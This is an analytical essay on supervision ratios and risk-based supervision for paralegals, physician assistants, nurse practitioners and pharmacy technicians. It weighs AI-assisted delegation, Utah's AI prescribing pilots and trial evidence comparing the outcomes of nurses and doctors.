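Supervisors may work remotely, and the SRA points out that sharing an office does not make supervision adequate. There should always be some direct discussion, which can be by telephone or video. If a paralegal and supervisor keep different hours, they can do part of this by email, as long as someone is available live when the paralegal needs help. The SRA suggests meeting in person when a worker is new or has made mistakes before. By contrast, Medicare's rule on direct supervision allows a video link but not the telephone, and does not require the doctor to speak to anyone over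 the link.

The guidance on AI is brief. The SRA wants people to review AI output and apply professional judgement to it, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for the service. It doesn't tell firms whether a paralegal with an AI tool needs more supervision than one without, and its own factors can support either answer. If the tool lets the paralegal handle twice as many cases, the workload has grown and the supervisor has more to check. But a good tool also counts as help available to the paralegal, which favours lighter supervision, and a firm that wants to save money will find this argument more attractive.

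The North Carolina Medical Board uses a similar list for doctors who supervise other licensed clinicians. Its *Physician Supervision of Other Licensed Health Care Professionals* (2007, amended 2021) lists nine factors, including the number of supervisees, for which it sets no maximum. Others include the distance between doctor and supervisee, the supervisee's training, and how long the two have worked together, which the SRA leaves out. The board expects the doctor and supervisee to set out the arrangement in writing.

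Such lists remind a conscientious supervisor what matters, but they don't weight the factors. A North Carolina doctor with twelve experienced supervisees in the same building and one with four beginners 100 miles away could both read the board's list and conclude that their supervision was appropriate. The board might disagree with either of them, but the doctors would have trouble predicting whether it would.

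### Four firms and their paralegals

The SRA tries to make its factors more concrete with fictional case studies. In four of them, one supervisor is responsible for six to twelve people.

| Fictional firm | People under one supervisor | What the supervisor sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on new leases | 6 paralegals | Only the questions they bring to her | £15,000 fine |
| Firm A, road accident claims | 3 legal executives, who manage 5 paralegals | Caseload data, audits and every medical report | Acceptable |
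| Firm H, high-volume work | 10 paralegals | Their work every few months | Not effective |
| Consumer claims | 12 paralegals | A list of files and the questions they bring to him | £30,000 fine |

Firm A's solicitor does most of her supervising in advance, by writing the standard documents and deciding which tasks the staff may do. The legal executives meet her every week, report exceptions and check that the paralegals follow her rules. She also looks at figures for each person's caseload, complaints and audit scores, and meets the paralegals as often as their experience requires. Staff may draft the letter that instructs a medical expert and summarise the expert's report, but only she decides whether the report is good enough and whether it helps the claim. As Legal Futures reads it, this arrangement can comply if she really keeps responsibility and oversight.

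Firm H's solicitor has his own clients and reviews the paralegals' work only every few months. He supervises only two more people than Firm A's solicitor but knows far less about their work. If a cap of eight forced the firm to move two paralegals elsewhere, he would still be too busy to supervise the rest.

A cap on the total number of people can't separate the acceptable firm from the others, because any limit that allowed Firm A's eight would also allow the lease firm's six. A limit of five that counted only people who report directly to the solicitor would classify all four firms correctly. But Firm H could meet that limit by putting two of its paralegals in charge of the other eight, without the solicitor reading any more files.

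The lease firm's case is also the closest of the four to the problems AI may bring. Its paralegals used a detailed template to advise clients buying from one housing developer. The developer changed its standard terms, but nobody updated the template, and the paralegals didn't realise they were supposed to read the leases as well. They had no doubts about the advice, so they had no reason to ask the partner about it. She checked only the work they asked about and did not investigate the first complaints, so the mistake went unnoticed for more than five years. An AI drafting tool trained on the old terms could repeat the same error in every document, and a supervisor who waited for questions would miss it.

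Flexible supervision can be stricter than a fixed ratio. The SRA describes another hypothetical business, Firm K, where junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work, some of it legal aid. The firm believes its supervisors can't realistically see every file, so they check a small sample. The SRA rejects this and says a firm whose business depends on junior staff doing high-risk work should pay for enough supervision. Requiring one supervisor for every four junior staff would not stop Firm K from checking too little if those four produced more files than the supervisor could read.

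The SRA invented these firms to illustrate its own approach, and it chose easy cases. Hardly anyone would defend reviewing a paralegal's work only every few months. A firm whose solicitor has a half-time caseload and reviews ten paralegals' work once a month would learn little from either Firm A or Firm H, and many real firms may be between the two.

### Whether anyone enforces the standard in time

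The main practical objection to flexible rules is that firms judge their own supervision first, and a regulator often looks at it only after something has gone wrong. Firms can also save money by hiring fewer supervisors. In the SRA's consumer claims example, the firm responded to the investigation by hiring three more full-time lawyers to supervise. Suppose each costs £50,000 a year. A firm that put off hiring them for five years would save £750,000, compared with a fine of £30,000 and whatever compensation it owed its clients. A firm that expects such a small penalty has little reason to judge its own supervision strictly.

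The collapse of SSB Group, a law firm in Sheffield, shows how long a regulator can take to act. SSB ran thousands of "no win, no fee" cases, mainly about cavity wall insulation, and went into administration in January 2024 owing £200 million. Many clients then unexpectedly faced demands for the other side's legal costs. New Law Journal reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had received more than 100 reports about the firm in the five years before the collapse, and that an independent review found the SRA had not acted effectively. The SRA apologised that it "did not act more quickly". In March 2026 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, publicly censured the SRA, according to the board's page on the regulator.

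The review examined how the SRA handled warnings in general, and a ratio might not have protected SSB's clients. But flexible standards depend more on an alert regulator than ratios do, because checking compliance with flexible standards means reading files and interviewing people, not just counting staff.

Even an attentive regulator can struggle to get firms to follow guidance. After reviewing firms that handle large numbers of consumer claims, the SRA concluded that some were ignoring its guidance and warnings. It made firms in that market sign a declaration that they understood and followed the rules, which again relies on firms to assess themselves. In July 2025 it had 95 open investigations into 76 such firms. Eleven months later it had 94 into 68, according to Solicitor News' *SRA targets risks in high-volume claims market with new consumer safeguards*. It had also closed seven firms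 and set up a team to spot problems earlier. The figures cover many kinds of alleged misconduct, so they don't show how often supervision was the problem.

Supporters of the flexible approach reply that firms still have to justify their supervision. The SRA expects a firm to be able to show which arrangements it has chosen for each area of work and why, given the risks. The firm should also decide how supervisors will record what they do, such as in meeting notes and file reviews. Solicitors have a professional duty to be able to justify their decisions, and the SRA can act on a serious failure of supervision even if no client was directly harmed.

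This would require Firm H's managers to write down that a solicitor with a full caseload would look at ten people's work every few months, and to explain why that was enough. An inspector could see the problem in minutes, before a client had lost anything. If the firm wrote down a better plan and ignored it, the missing notes of meetings and reviews would be a clue but not proof, because the SRA does not expect a note of every informal conversation. The record can protect clients only if someone asks to see it before complaints arrive.

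Like caps, written plans can also help supervisors resist pressure from their employers. The SRA tells solicitors to consider whether they can, in practice, control the work they take on. Suppose a solicitor has 20 hours a week for supervision, and her firm's plan allows two hours for each paralegal. When her manager asks her to take an eleventh paralegal, she can refuse by pointing to the firm's own figures. But the manager can rewrite the plan to allow 90 minutes each, whereas he couldn't change a cap set by law.

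## The case for wider delegation as AI improves

Caps and risk-based supervision are both designed for supervisors who know more about the task than the workers do. Advocates of wider delegation expect AI to narrow that gap. If software can supply most of what a dermatologist knows about rashes, a nurse practitioner who uses it may not need a doctor to supervise her, and a law that requires one makes her patients wait longer and pay more.

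The labour economist David Autor makes the economic case in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, an essay for Noema magazine. Older computers could only follow explicit rules, so they took over clerical work and left judgement to people with degrees, whose pay rose. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up judgement that nobody has written down as rules. Autor thinks it could therefore help many more people make decisions that only doctors, lawyers and other elite experts now make. He also expects this to make these experts' services cheaper, and cites an estimate by two Federal Reserve economists that American healthcare prices rose by about 200% relative to household incomes over four decades.

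Autor's main example predates AI. Nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe, which only doctors used to do, and their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor mostly credits institutions. From the 1960s, nurses and doctors set up training programmes and certification, and fought the American Medical Association for changes in the law. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, but those nurses already had a master's degree. The example supports Autor's claim that a new group of workers can take over expert decisions, though software played a small part in this case.

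Autor's argument depends on training, because AI can help people who already have a foundation in the field but is a hazard to those who don't. He imagines replacing his fuse box by following a YouTube video, then finding that his wiring doesn't match the video's. An electrician would know what to do next, but Autor might start a fire. In medicine, he thinks an experienced worker could learn to use a new type of catheter with guidance from AI. An untrained adult might manage it too, until something unexpected happened and the patient needed someone with medical judgement.

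In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the academic version of the essay, he calls his thesis "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". A clinic could use a diagnostic tool to let its nurses do more, or to replace them with people who have no foundational training.

### Which tasks the software takes over

Whether automation opens a job to less-trained people depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* compares two American jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed training. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay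 fell from $14.30 to $12.43. *Expertise* finds the same pattern across 303 occupations.

They argue that a worker must be able to do every task that remains in the job, so the hardest remaining task determines who can be hired. Suppose AI identifies the rash and nobody needs to check the answer. The hardest task left may be taking a good photograph, and the clinic can hire someone with much less training than a nurse practitioner. But if the nurse has to notice when the AI is wrong, that may be the hardest part of the visit, and the job would then need as much expertise as before.

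The data end before generative AI, and they cover pay and employment, not the quality of the work. They are also in slight tension with Autor's hopes for the middle class, because pay in an occupation tends to fall when automation lets less expert workers into it, although the new entrants may still earn more than they did elsewhere.

### Shortages and the campaign to change the law

A cap on how many physician assistants a doctor may supervise does most harm where there are few doctors. Suppose a rural county has one doctor willing to supervise, and each assistant can see 15 patients a day. A cap of four limits the assistants to 60 patients a day in total, while a cap of eight would allow 120. Employers in this county can't find another supervisor, though defenders of caps say they always can. Patients who can't see a lightly supervised assistant may therefore get no appointment.

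*Aging Well with AI* (2025) describes the shortage as national, citing a projection that the United States could lack up to 124,000 physicians by 2034. It is the first of two white papers on AI and healthcare staffing written by a consultancy, the LINUS Group. HealthFORCE, a coalition of healthcare organisations, commissioned both with West Health and the American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA), the national body for physician assistants. AAPA's chief executive founded HealthFORCE, and two philanthropists, Gary and Mary West, are West Health's only funders. A profession that would gain from looser supervision therefore helped to commission the argument for it. Doctors' organisations have a similar stake in much of what they publish on the other side.

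The first paper calls for streamlined state regulation and says little about supervision. Two weeks later, the sponsors went further in West Health's *New White Paper Urges Policymakers to Modernize Practice Laws* (2025), the press release for the second paper. They warned that even promising AI tools would stall if "outdated supervision requirements" still bound the people using them. They want state and federal law to let physician assistants and nurse practitioners work to the full extent of their training. They also want payment that rewards results instead of volume, simpler billing paperwork and national safety standards for AI.

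The sponsors would first introduce scribes that write up visits, software that manages referrals, and training on demand. A scribe saves a physician assistant time but doesn't help her recognise a melanoma, so it gives little reason to change who supervises her. AI-assisted diagnosis might give a stronger reason, but the sponsors count it among the more complex uses. In a companion paper, *The Future of the Healthcare Workforce*, they class AI in clinical decisions as high-risk and call for clear guidelines on human oversight.

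Advocates often combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that physician assistants are already competent to do more than the law allows. If so, legislators should change the law whether or not AI improves, and the relevant evidence is how patients fare under their care now. The second is that AI makes physician assistants competent to do things they couldn't do before. The argument that they should practice to "the full extent of their training" supports the first claim but would not cover a diagnosis that an assistant could make only with software.

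The federal government has begun to reward states for loosening supervision of physician assistants. AAPA (2025) reports that CMS used the academy's own rating of states' physician assistant laws to help decide how much each state received from a rural healthcare fund. A state with strict supervision rules could therefore receive less money under a rating system written by the profession being supervised.

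### How California went from four to eight

California took two steps towards a general limit of eight physician assistants per doctor. The first was AB 1070, a 2023 bill that made an exception for home health evaluations. According to the Medical Board of California, the bill's author argued that these visits lasted 50 minutes on average and let clinicians see safety hazards, food shortages and loneliness that they would never see in a doctor's office. He called some of the existing supervision unnecessary and a burden on doctors. The physician assistants' state association supported the bill, and the board was the only organised opponent its staff found.

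The exception did not cover treatment or prescribing, so a supervisor who missed a call was unlikely to have missed an emergency. The second step removed that safeguard. AB 1501, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, allows eight physician assistants per doctor in every setting, according to Hooper Lundy's *New California Law Increases Maximum Physician-to-PA Supervision Ratio*. A doctor may now supervise eight people who diagnose and prescribe in an emergency department, as long as the doctor is available for consultation.

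The law firm Hooper Lundy links the change to staff shortages and the state's general move towards independent practice, and doesn't list AI as a reason. It warns clients that the higher ratio may increase the risk to patients by stretching supervisors, and that insurers may set stricter limits than the state.

California doubled the limit in a routine bill. AB 1501 mainly extends the California Physician Assistant Board's existence to 2030 and also sets licence fees, according to the board's *Legislation Impacting the Physician Assistant Board* (2025). The legislature asked for a review of practice agreements, which set out what each assistant may do, including their effects on patient care, but it will get the results after the new limit has taken effect. California had waived supervision of physician assistants altogether for three years during the pandemic, which would have been a good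 opportunity to measure what supervision adds.

### Pharmacy technicians

States were loosening limits on how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise well before generative AI arrived. Broughel and Yatsyshina (2021) compared the limits in 2016 and 2020 in *Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements*, a survey for the free-market Mercatus Center. Idaho, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin abolished theirs, bringing the number of states without one to 22. Broughel and Yatsyshina count nine more states that relaxed their limits and only one, Tennessee, that tightened them. Their nine include South Dakota, although their table shows it introducing a limit of three in hospitals, which previously had none. At least seven states also raised, suspended or allowed exceptions to their limits during the pandemic.

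Broughel and Yatsyshina argue that a strict ratio can make pharmacies less safe, because a pharmacist with too few technicians has to do routine work, such as counting tablets, and has less attention left for the decisions that need a pharmacist. They find "little or no academic evidence" that the public needs ratios, and add that pharmacies in states without them don't appear to be less safe. But they give no error rates for either group of states, so their claim about safety has about as little support as the one they criticise. With so little evidence, whether someone would keep the ratio depends on whether they think the state must justify every restriction or see the ratio as a safeguard that should stay until somebody shows that it does nothing.

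Abolishing a ratio doesn't necessarily give technicians more authority. When Washington dropped its limit of three technicians per pharmacist, it required each pharmacy's responsible manager to ensure that the pharmacists on duty could supervise the technicians satisfactorily. English solicitors work under the same risk-based standard. Technicians in Washington may still make only the decisions they could make before.

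State rules have changed unevenly since 2020. Arkansas allowed three technicians at the time of the survey and now allows four support staff. Minnesota's limit was the same in April 2026 as in 2020. California is now in the second phase of AB 890, a 2020 law that creates two new categories of certification for nurse practitioners, according to the National Law Review.

### Licensing the AI like a junior clinician

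Some researchers would license the software as well as the people who use it. In November 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that generative AI should earn a licence much as physician assistants and nurse practitioners do. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from the university's health economics institute, sets out the stages:

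1. The AI passes an examination in each function it will perform, such as reading images.
2. It works under supervision in approved health systems, in the equivalent of a doctor's residency.
3. A licence specifies its functions, its patients, and how much it may do on its own.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow, monitors the results, and can switch the AI off.
5. The developer repeats updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board can require changes or revoke the licence.

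Bressman and his colleagues think the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) current approval system suits a tool that one manufacturer makes for one narrow task. Generative AI can do many tasks, and one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add features, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. They would keep the FDA's role in testing before release. For risky functions, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable, and liability would move to the developer as the AI gained independence.

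Comparing an AI system to a junior clinician works well for testing but poorly for setting supervision ratios. A physician assistant sees one patient at a time, whereas a single AI system could advise 40 clinics at once and make the same mistake in all of them. It isn't obvious whether a supervisor should count that system as one junior colleague or as 40, and existing caps don't count it at all. But a licensing board that found the mistake could have it corrected in every clinic at once, whereas a doctor who corrects one nurse fixes the mistake only in that nurse's work.

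A licence for the AI also leaves open who may act as its supervising clinician. If a nurse practitioner can fill that role, she could supervise the AI while a doctor supervises her. That doctor would need to know about the AI's mistakes as well as hers.

### Utah's staged reduction of oversight

Utah is trying something similar on a small scale. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry to do this.

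Utah's first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. In a letter on 20 April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and in October it approved another pilot with a different company.

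Utah's new pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. It will last one year and cover only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in three stages. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the equivalent figures for Doctronic.

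| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews existing prescriptions | Writes first prescriptions for acne |
| A doctor checks before the patient gets the drug | First 250 renewals in each drug class | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every case afterwards | No such stage | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | Random sample of about 10% | Weekly sample |
| Price | $4 a renewal | From $4.99 a month |

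After the first 100 patients, a doctor can no longer stop a bad prescription, only correct one that the patient may already be using. This is the change that matters most to a patient. Acne cream is a sensible place to try this, since most mistakes will cause a sore face and not a hospital admission. How much 100 patients without a bad prescription would prove about the AI is a separate, statistical question.

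Doctronic's 10% sample gives doctors more to read as the AI prescribes more, but Nolla's weekly sample might not grow with volume. If it were fixed at 50 cases, doctors would review half the cases in a week with 100 and only 1% in a week with 5,000.

Neither pilot involves a less-credentialed worker, but a clinic could use the same stages for one. The distant doctor could approve the nurse's first 100 AI-assisted skin diagnoses, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check only a sample. Software can handle 500 patients in a few days, but a nurse who sees three rashes a week would need eight months to reach her 100th and more than three years to reach her 500th. By then the clinic would probably have replaced the tool. If every major update restarted the count, she might never finish, but without a restart the doctor would be relaxing supervision based on her results with a tool she no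 longer used.

### Why a tool's average accuracy is not enough

Companies usually argue for more autonomy by citing an average. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). But agreement can be high simply because most cases have the same answer. If doctors would approve 97 of every 100 renewal requests, software that approved all of them would agree with the doctors 97% of the time and miss every patient who should have stopped the drug.

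Even a fair average describes only the tool, and a patient's risk also depends on what the nurse does with its answers. Suppose the tool names the wrong condition in 5% of cases, and one nurse corrects 60% of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers. Her patients get a wrong diagnosis about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01), which is better than the tool alone, so she could reasonably have more authority. Another nurse corrects only 10% of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 3% of the right answers. Her patients get a wrong diagnosis about 7% of the time, which is worse than the tool alone.

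With a better tool, both nurses could do worse than the software alone. If the tool were wrong only 1% of the time and the nurses behaved as before, their error rates would be about 1.4% and 3.9%. In practice they would probably overrule it less as they came to trust it, though they might also catch fewer of its mistakes. This complicates the case for wider delegation, because the user needs enough expertise to correct a mediocre tool but has little to add to the diagnosis when the tool is nearly perfect. The second case favours Utah's approach of leaving the user out, although a nurse would still matter for everything else, such as examining the patient and noticing that he has lost weight since his last visit.

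Full professional training doesn't guarantee that people will use an AI tool well. Autor describes an experiment in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned AI assistance to radiologists. The AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, yet it did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled it when it was confident, and gave up their own better judgement when it was unsure. Autor also cites trials in which AI helped novices in other jobs, but he concludes from this experiment that radiologists need training in how to use the tool. The foundational training he sets as a condition must then cover when to disbelieve the software, which a nursing or medical degree may not teach.

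Before widening a nurse's authority because she has an AI tool, a regulator could test her on cases that the tool gets wrong. An ordinary sample of cases would be inadequate, because if the tool is right 95% of the time, a nurse could score 95% by accepting every answer without looking at the patient.

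## Whether less-credentialed workers get the same results

The argument that less-credentialed workers could safely do more than the law allows is much older than AI. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested it by giving nurses some of doctors' usual work, which health officials call task-shifting, and comparing how patients fare. In *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They concluded that trained nurses probably do as well as doctors, or slightly better. Doctors' organisations prefer to cite a newer, much larger study of American emergency departments, where nurse practitioners did slightly worse on average.

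### How a trial can show that nurses do no worse

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two groups perform equally well. If ten patients see a nurse and ten see a doctor, researchers will probably find no significant difference even if the nurse is a good deal worse, because 20 patients are too few to show the difference.

A non-inferiority trial deals with this problem. Before it starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The nurses pass only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. A very small trial gives a wide interval, so the nurses would usually fail even if they were as good as the doctors.

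Ian Sanne and colleagues used this design at two South African clinics in *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy (CIPRA-SA)* (2010). They randomly assigned 404 patients to nurses and 408 to doctors, who monitored their HIV drug treatment. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient died, the drugs stopped controlling the virus, side effects forced a change, or the patient didn't keep to the visit schedule. After a median of 120 weeks, treatment had failed for 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors', according to HealthDay's *Nurses Safely and Effectively Manage HIV Therapy*.

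The hazard ratio compares how quickly failures occurred in the nurse and doctor groups. Laurant and colleagues report it as 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.33. The whole interval is below 1.40, the margin for judging nurses no worse than doctors, according to the abstract as it appears in *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV* (2012), so the nurses met that standard.

That margin was generous. If treatment fails for 44% of doctors' patients, a hazard ratio of 1.40 implies failure for about 56% of nurses' patients (1 − 0.56^1.4), or 12 more in every hundred. The trial ruled out a failure rate above about 54% for nurses' patients. Ten of the nurses' patients and eleven of the doctors' died, too few to show that nurses were equally good at keeping people alive. The interval for deaths runs from 0.39 to 2.17, which includes a halving and a doubling of the death rate.

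### Letting nurses start HIV treatment

In CIPRA-SA, a doctor had started every patient's treatment before the trial assigned anyone to a nurse, according to aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial*. A second South African trial, STRETCH, also had nurses start treatment. It randomly assigned 31 clinics rather than individual patients, as Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) report in *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses*. Nurses in 16 clinics learned first to renew prescriptions and then to start treatment, while doctors continued to do both in the other 15.

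The evidence of equivalence was convincing for renewing prescriptions. Among 6,231 patients already on treatment, the drugs were suppressing the virus a year later in 71% of those at the nurses' clinics and 70% of those at the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.4 percentage points worse to 4.6 points better, which is within the six points either way that Fairall and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. They counted patients with no test result as failures, and among patients with a result, the share was about 84% in both groups.

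The results for starting treatment are harder to interpret. Many South Africans were dying while they waited for a doctor to prescribe the drugs, so Fairall and colleagues hoped nurses would save lives by shortening the wait. Among 9,252 patients who had not yet started treatment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.94, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.15. This makes an increase of more than 15% in the death rate unlikely, but it doesn't show that nurses saved lives.

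But nurses started only 26% of the treatments at their own clinics, and doctors started the rest. Many nurses hesitated to prescribe when they could refer the patient instead. The province also went three months without money for the drugs, and its health department sent more doctors to the comparison clinics. The trial therefore tested the effect of letting nurses start treatment more than how well they do it. The nurses' clinics did diagnose tuberculosis in more of these patients, 20% against 13%, which suggests that the training improved their care in other ways.

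In *STRETCHing HIV treatment*, Chen and Alam (2019) independently reanalysed the data and reached the same main conclusions, although they couldn't check how much the missing results mattered.

### Caesarean sections by clinical officers

In parts of Africa, task-shifting extends to major surgery. Clinical officers are health workers without medical degrees who are trained to diagnose, treat and sometimes operate. *Trends in the aetiology of urogenital fistula* lists five sub-Saharan countries that let them perform caesareans. It also summarises a 2011 meta-analysis by Wilson and colleagues, which pooled six studies covering 16,018 women. The meta-analysis found no difference in deaths between clinical officers' patients and doctors' patients, but clinical officers' patients had more complications after surgery.

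None of the six studies was randomised, so the two groups may have operated on different kinds of patients. The review *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* reports that in nine hospitals in Sierra Leone, emergencies made up 81% of the caesareans that non-physicians performed and 89% of those that doctors performed. A simple comparison there would make the non-physicians look better than they were. Elsewhere, a comparison could make clinical officers look worse than they are if they work in hospitals with worse equipment, because the equipment could account for some of their complications.

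The doctors in these studies were not senior specialists either, so matching their results is a lower standard than matching an obstetrician's. But an obstetrician may not be available. *Postoperative outcome of caesarean sections and other major emergency obstetric surgery* (Chilopora, Pereira and colleagues, 2007) covers 2,131 consecutive operations in 38 district hospitals in Malawi, where clinical officers perform much of the major emergency surgery because there is no doctor to do it. For a woman in obstructed labour, an operation with a somewhat higher risk of complications is far better than none. This is a good reason to let clinical officers operate in rural Malawi, but it is much weaker when a city hospital wants to use them to save on surgeons' salaries.

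### Nurses in primary care

The trials that Laurant and colleagues reviewed come mostly from rich countries, and the nurses did a wider range of work. Some managed diabetes or arthritis, while others were the first to see patients with new complaints, including urgent ones. In the eight trials that reported deaths, which had 36,529 patients, nurses' patients were 0.77 times as likely to die as doctors' patients (confidence interval 0.57 to 1.03). Nurses' patients also had lower systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings), by 3.7 points (1.4 to 6.0), and were slightly more satisfied. Nurses' consultations took longer, and the reviewers could not tell whether using nurses saved money.

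The trials provide no evidence that nurses are more dangerous than doctors, but the data on deaths are too weak to establish that nurses are safer. The result rests on roughly 200 deaths, about six per thousand patients, in trials of very different kinds. Leaving out a single trial changes the ratio from 0.77 to 0.56 and makes it statistically significant, but it is hard to believe that seeing a nurse instead of a doctor nearly halves a patient's risk of death. Laurant and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

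### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

The Cochrane review excluded hospital emergency departments because their patients are often much sicker. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The VHA had let nurse practitioners work without a supervising physician since December 2016, so Chan and Chen could observe them working independently. They revised the paper in December 2025, and it has since appeared online in the *American Economic Review*.

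The departments gave nurse practitioners younger and healthier patients than they gave doctors, and those patients would probably have done better with anyone. Within 30 days, 0.8% of the nurse practitioners' patients had a preventable hospitalisation, compared with 1.4% of the doctors' patients. (A preventable hospitalisation is one for a condition that good earlier care can often keep from becoming serious.) The nurse practitioners' patients also left sooner, and their care cost less.

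Chan and Chen used the staff rota to separate the clinician's effect from the mix of patients. Suppose one nurse practitioner is on duty one Tuesday and two the next. The hospital set the rota months earlier, so similar patients should arrive on both days, but more will see a nurse practitioner on the second. If patients as a whole do worse on days with more nurse practitioners, the difference can't come from giving nurse practitioners easier cases, because the comparison includes everyone who arrived.

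Each additional nurse practitioner on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points and the preventable hospitalisation rate among all patients by 0.047 points. If the extra hospitalisations came only from the 18.6% of patients who saw a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor, their rate rose by 0.047 ÷ 0.186, or about 0.25 points. This is one extra hospitalisation for every 400 of these patients, a 20% increase on the average rate. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.49 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

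The method works only if extra nurse practitioners affect patients just by treating them. If they constantly interrupted the doctors with questions, the doctors' own patients might suffer too, and the calculation would wrongly count that harm as an effect of the nurse practitioners' care. Chan and Chen checked this with patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before nurse practitioners usually started work, and were still there when the shift began. These patients did no worse on days when nurse practitioners came in. The types of patient and the doctors on duty were also similar regardless of how many nurse practitioners were working.

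Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, or about 18 minutes, and their care cost 7% more. They ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often. They also prescribed more antibiotics, yet more of their patients came back with infections. Chan and Chen found no clear difference in deaths within 30 days, when about 1.2% of all patients died. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.34 percentage points lower to 0.11 percentage points higher.

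The American Medical Association has used the study in its campaign against wider authority for nurse practitioners. O'Reilly, in the association's news report *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, opens by stating that nurse practitioners increased spending by $129 million. But that figure is a projection of the yearly cost, after salary savings, if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of all the VHA's emergency patients. Before salary savings, the projected cost is $197 million, with an interval from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. If nurse practitioners treated only the least complex quarter of patients, the projected net cost would fall to $29 million.

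### Known diagnoses and new symptoms

The results differ partly because nurses in the HIV trials had fewer hard decisions to make. A blood test had already established what was wrong. Guidelines specified the standard drugs, and in STRETCH they also listed which patients a nurse should refer to a doctor. When a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, the clinician first has to work out which guideline applies. The British dispute over whether physician assistants should see undifferentiated patients, whose problem has not yet been diagnosed, is about the same distinction.

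| Study | What was known at the start | What the less-credentialed worker had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPRA-SA | Diagnosis and first choice of drugs | Whether treatment was working and safe | Within the margin |
| STRETCH (Fairall and colleagues) | Diagnosis, standard drugs and grounds for referral | Whether to start or renew the standard drugs | Equivalent for renewals; no clear difference in deaths among new patients |
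| Primary care trials (Laurant and colleagues) | A diagnosis in some trials, only symptoms in others | Anything from adjusting treatment to making a diagnosis | Similar or slightly better |
| Emergency departments (Chan and Chen) | Symptoms and a first judgement of urgency | Diagnosis, tests, treatment and admission | One extra preventable hospitalisation per 400 patients |

The primary care trials don't fully fit this explanation, because some of those nurses also saw patients with new symptoms, though perhaps fewer of their patients had anything dangerous. Janet Currie and Jonathan Zhang (2025) found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors in the VHA's primary care clinics. But almost all of their data come from before the VHA let nurse practitioners work independently, so most of these clinicians worked under a doctor's supervision.

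The primary care trials may also have been too small to detect a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in preventable hospitalisations from 1.25% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group. The two groups together would have nearly twice as many patients as all eight trials that reported deaths. Nurses in primary care could therefore have the same small disadvantage as those in the emergency departments and it could have gone undetected in these trials, or they could equally have none.

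Extra spending under nurse practitioners was 7% for patients in the second-lowest quarter of complexity and 12% for those in the highest, which supports giving doctors the complicated cases. But the extra preventable hospitalisations occurred among the simpler cases. For the most complex quarter, nurse practitioners kept patients 28% longer and had no significant increase in preventable hospitalisations. One possible explanation is that they took more care when a case was obviously difficult and missed things when it looked easy. If so, sending only complicated patients to doctors would leave much of the problem in place, and so would waiting for nurse practitioners to ask for help.

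### Individuals differ more than professions

The cost of a patient's care depends more on the individual clinician than on whether that clinician is a doctor or a nurse practitioner. Chan and Chen estimated how much each clinician's patients cost, including hospital admissions and later preventable hospitalisations. Nurse practitioners' patients cost 6.7% more than doctors' patients on average. But within each profession, the patients of a clinician one standard deviation above average cost over 20% more than the average. If one nurse practitioner and one doctor were picked at random, the nurse practitioner's patients would cost less 38% of the time.

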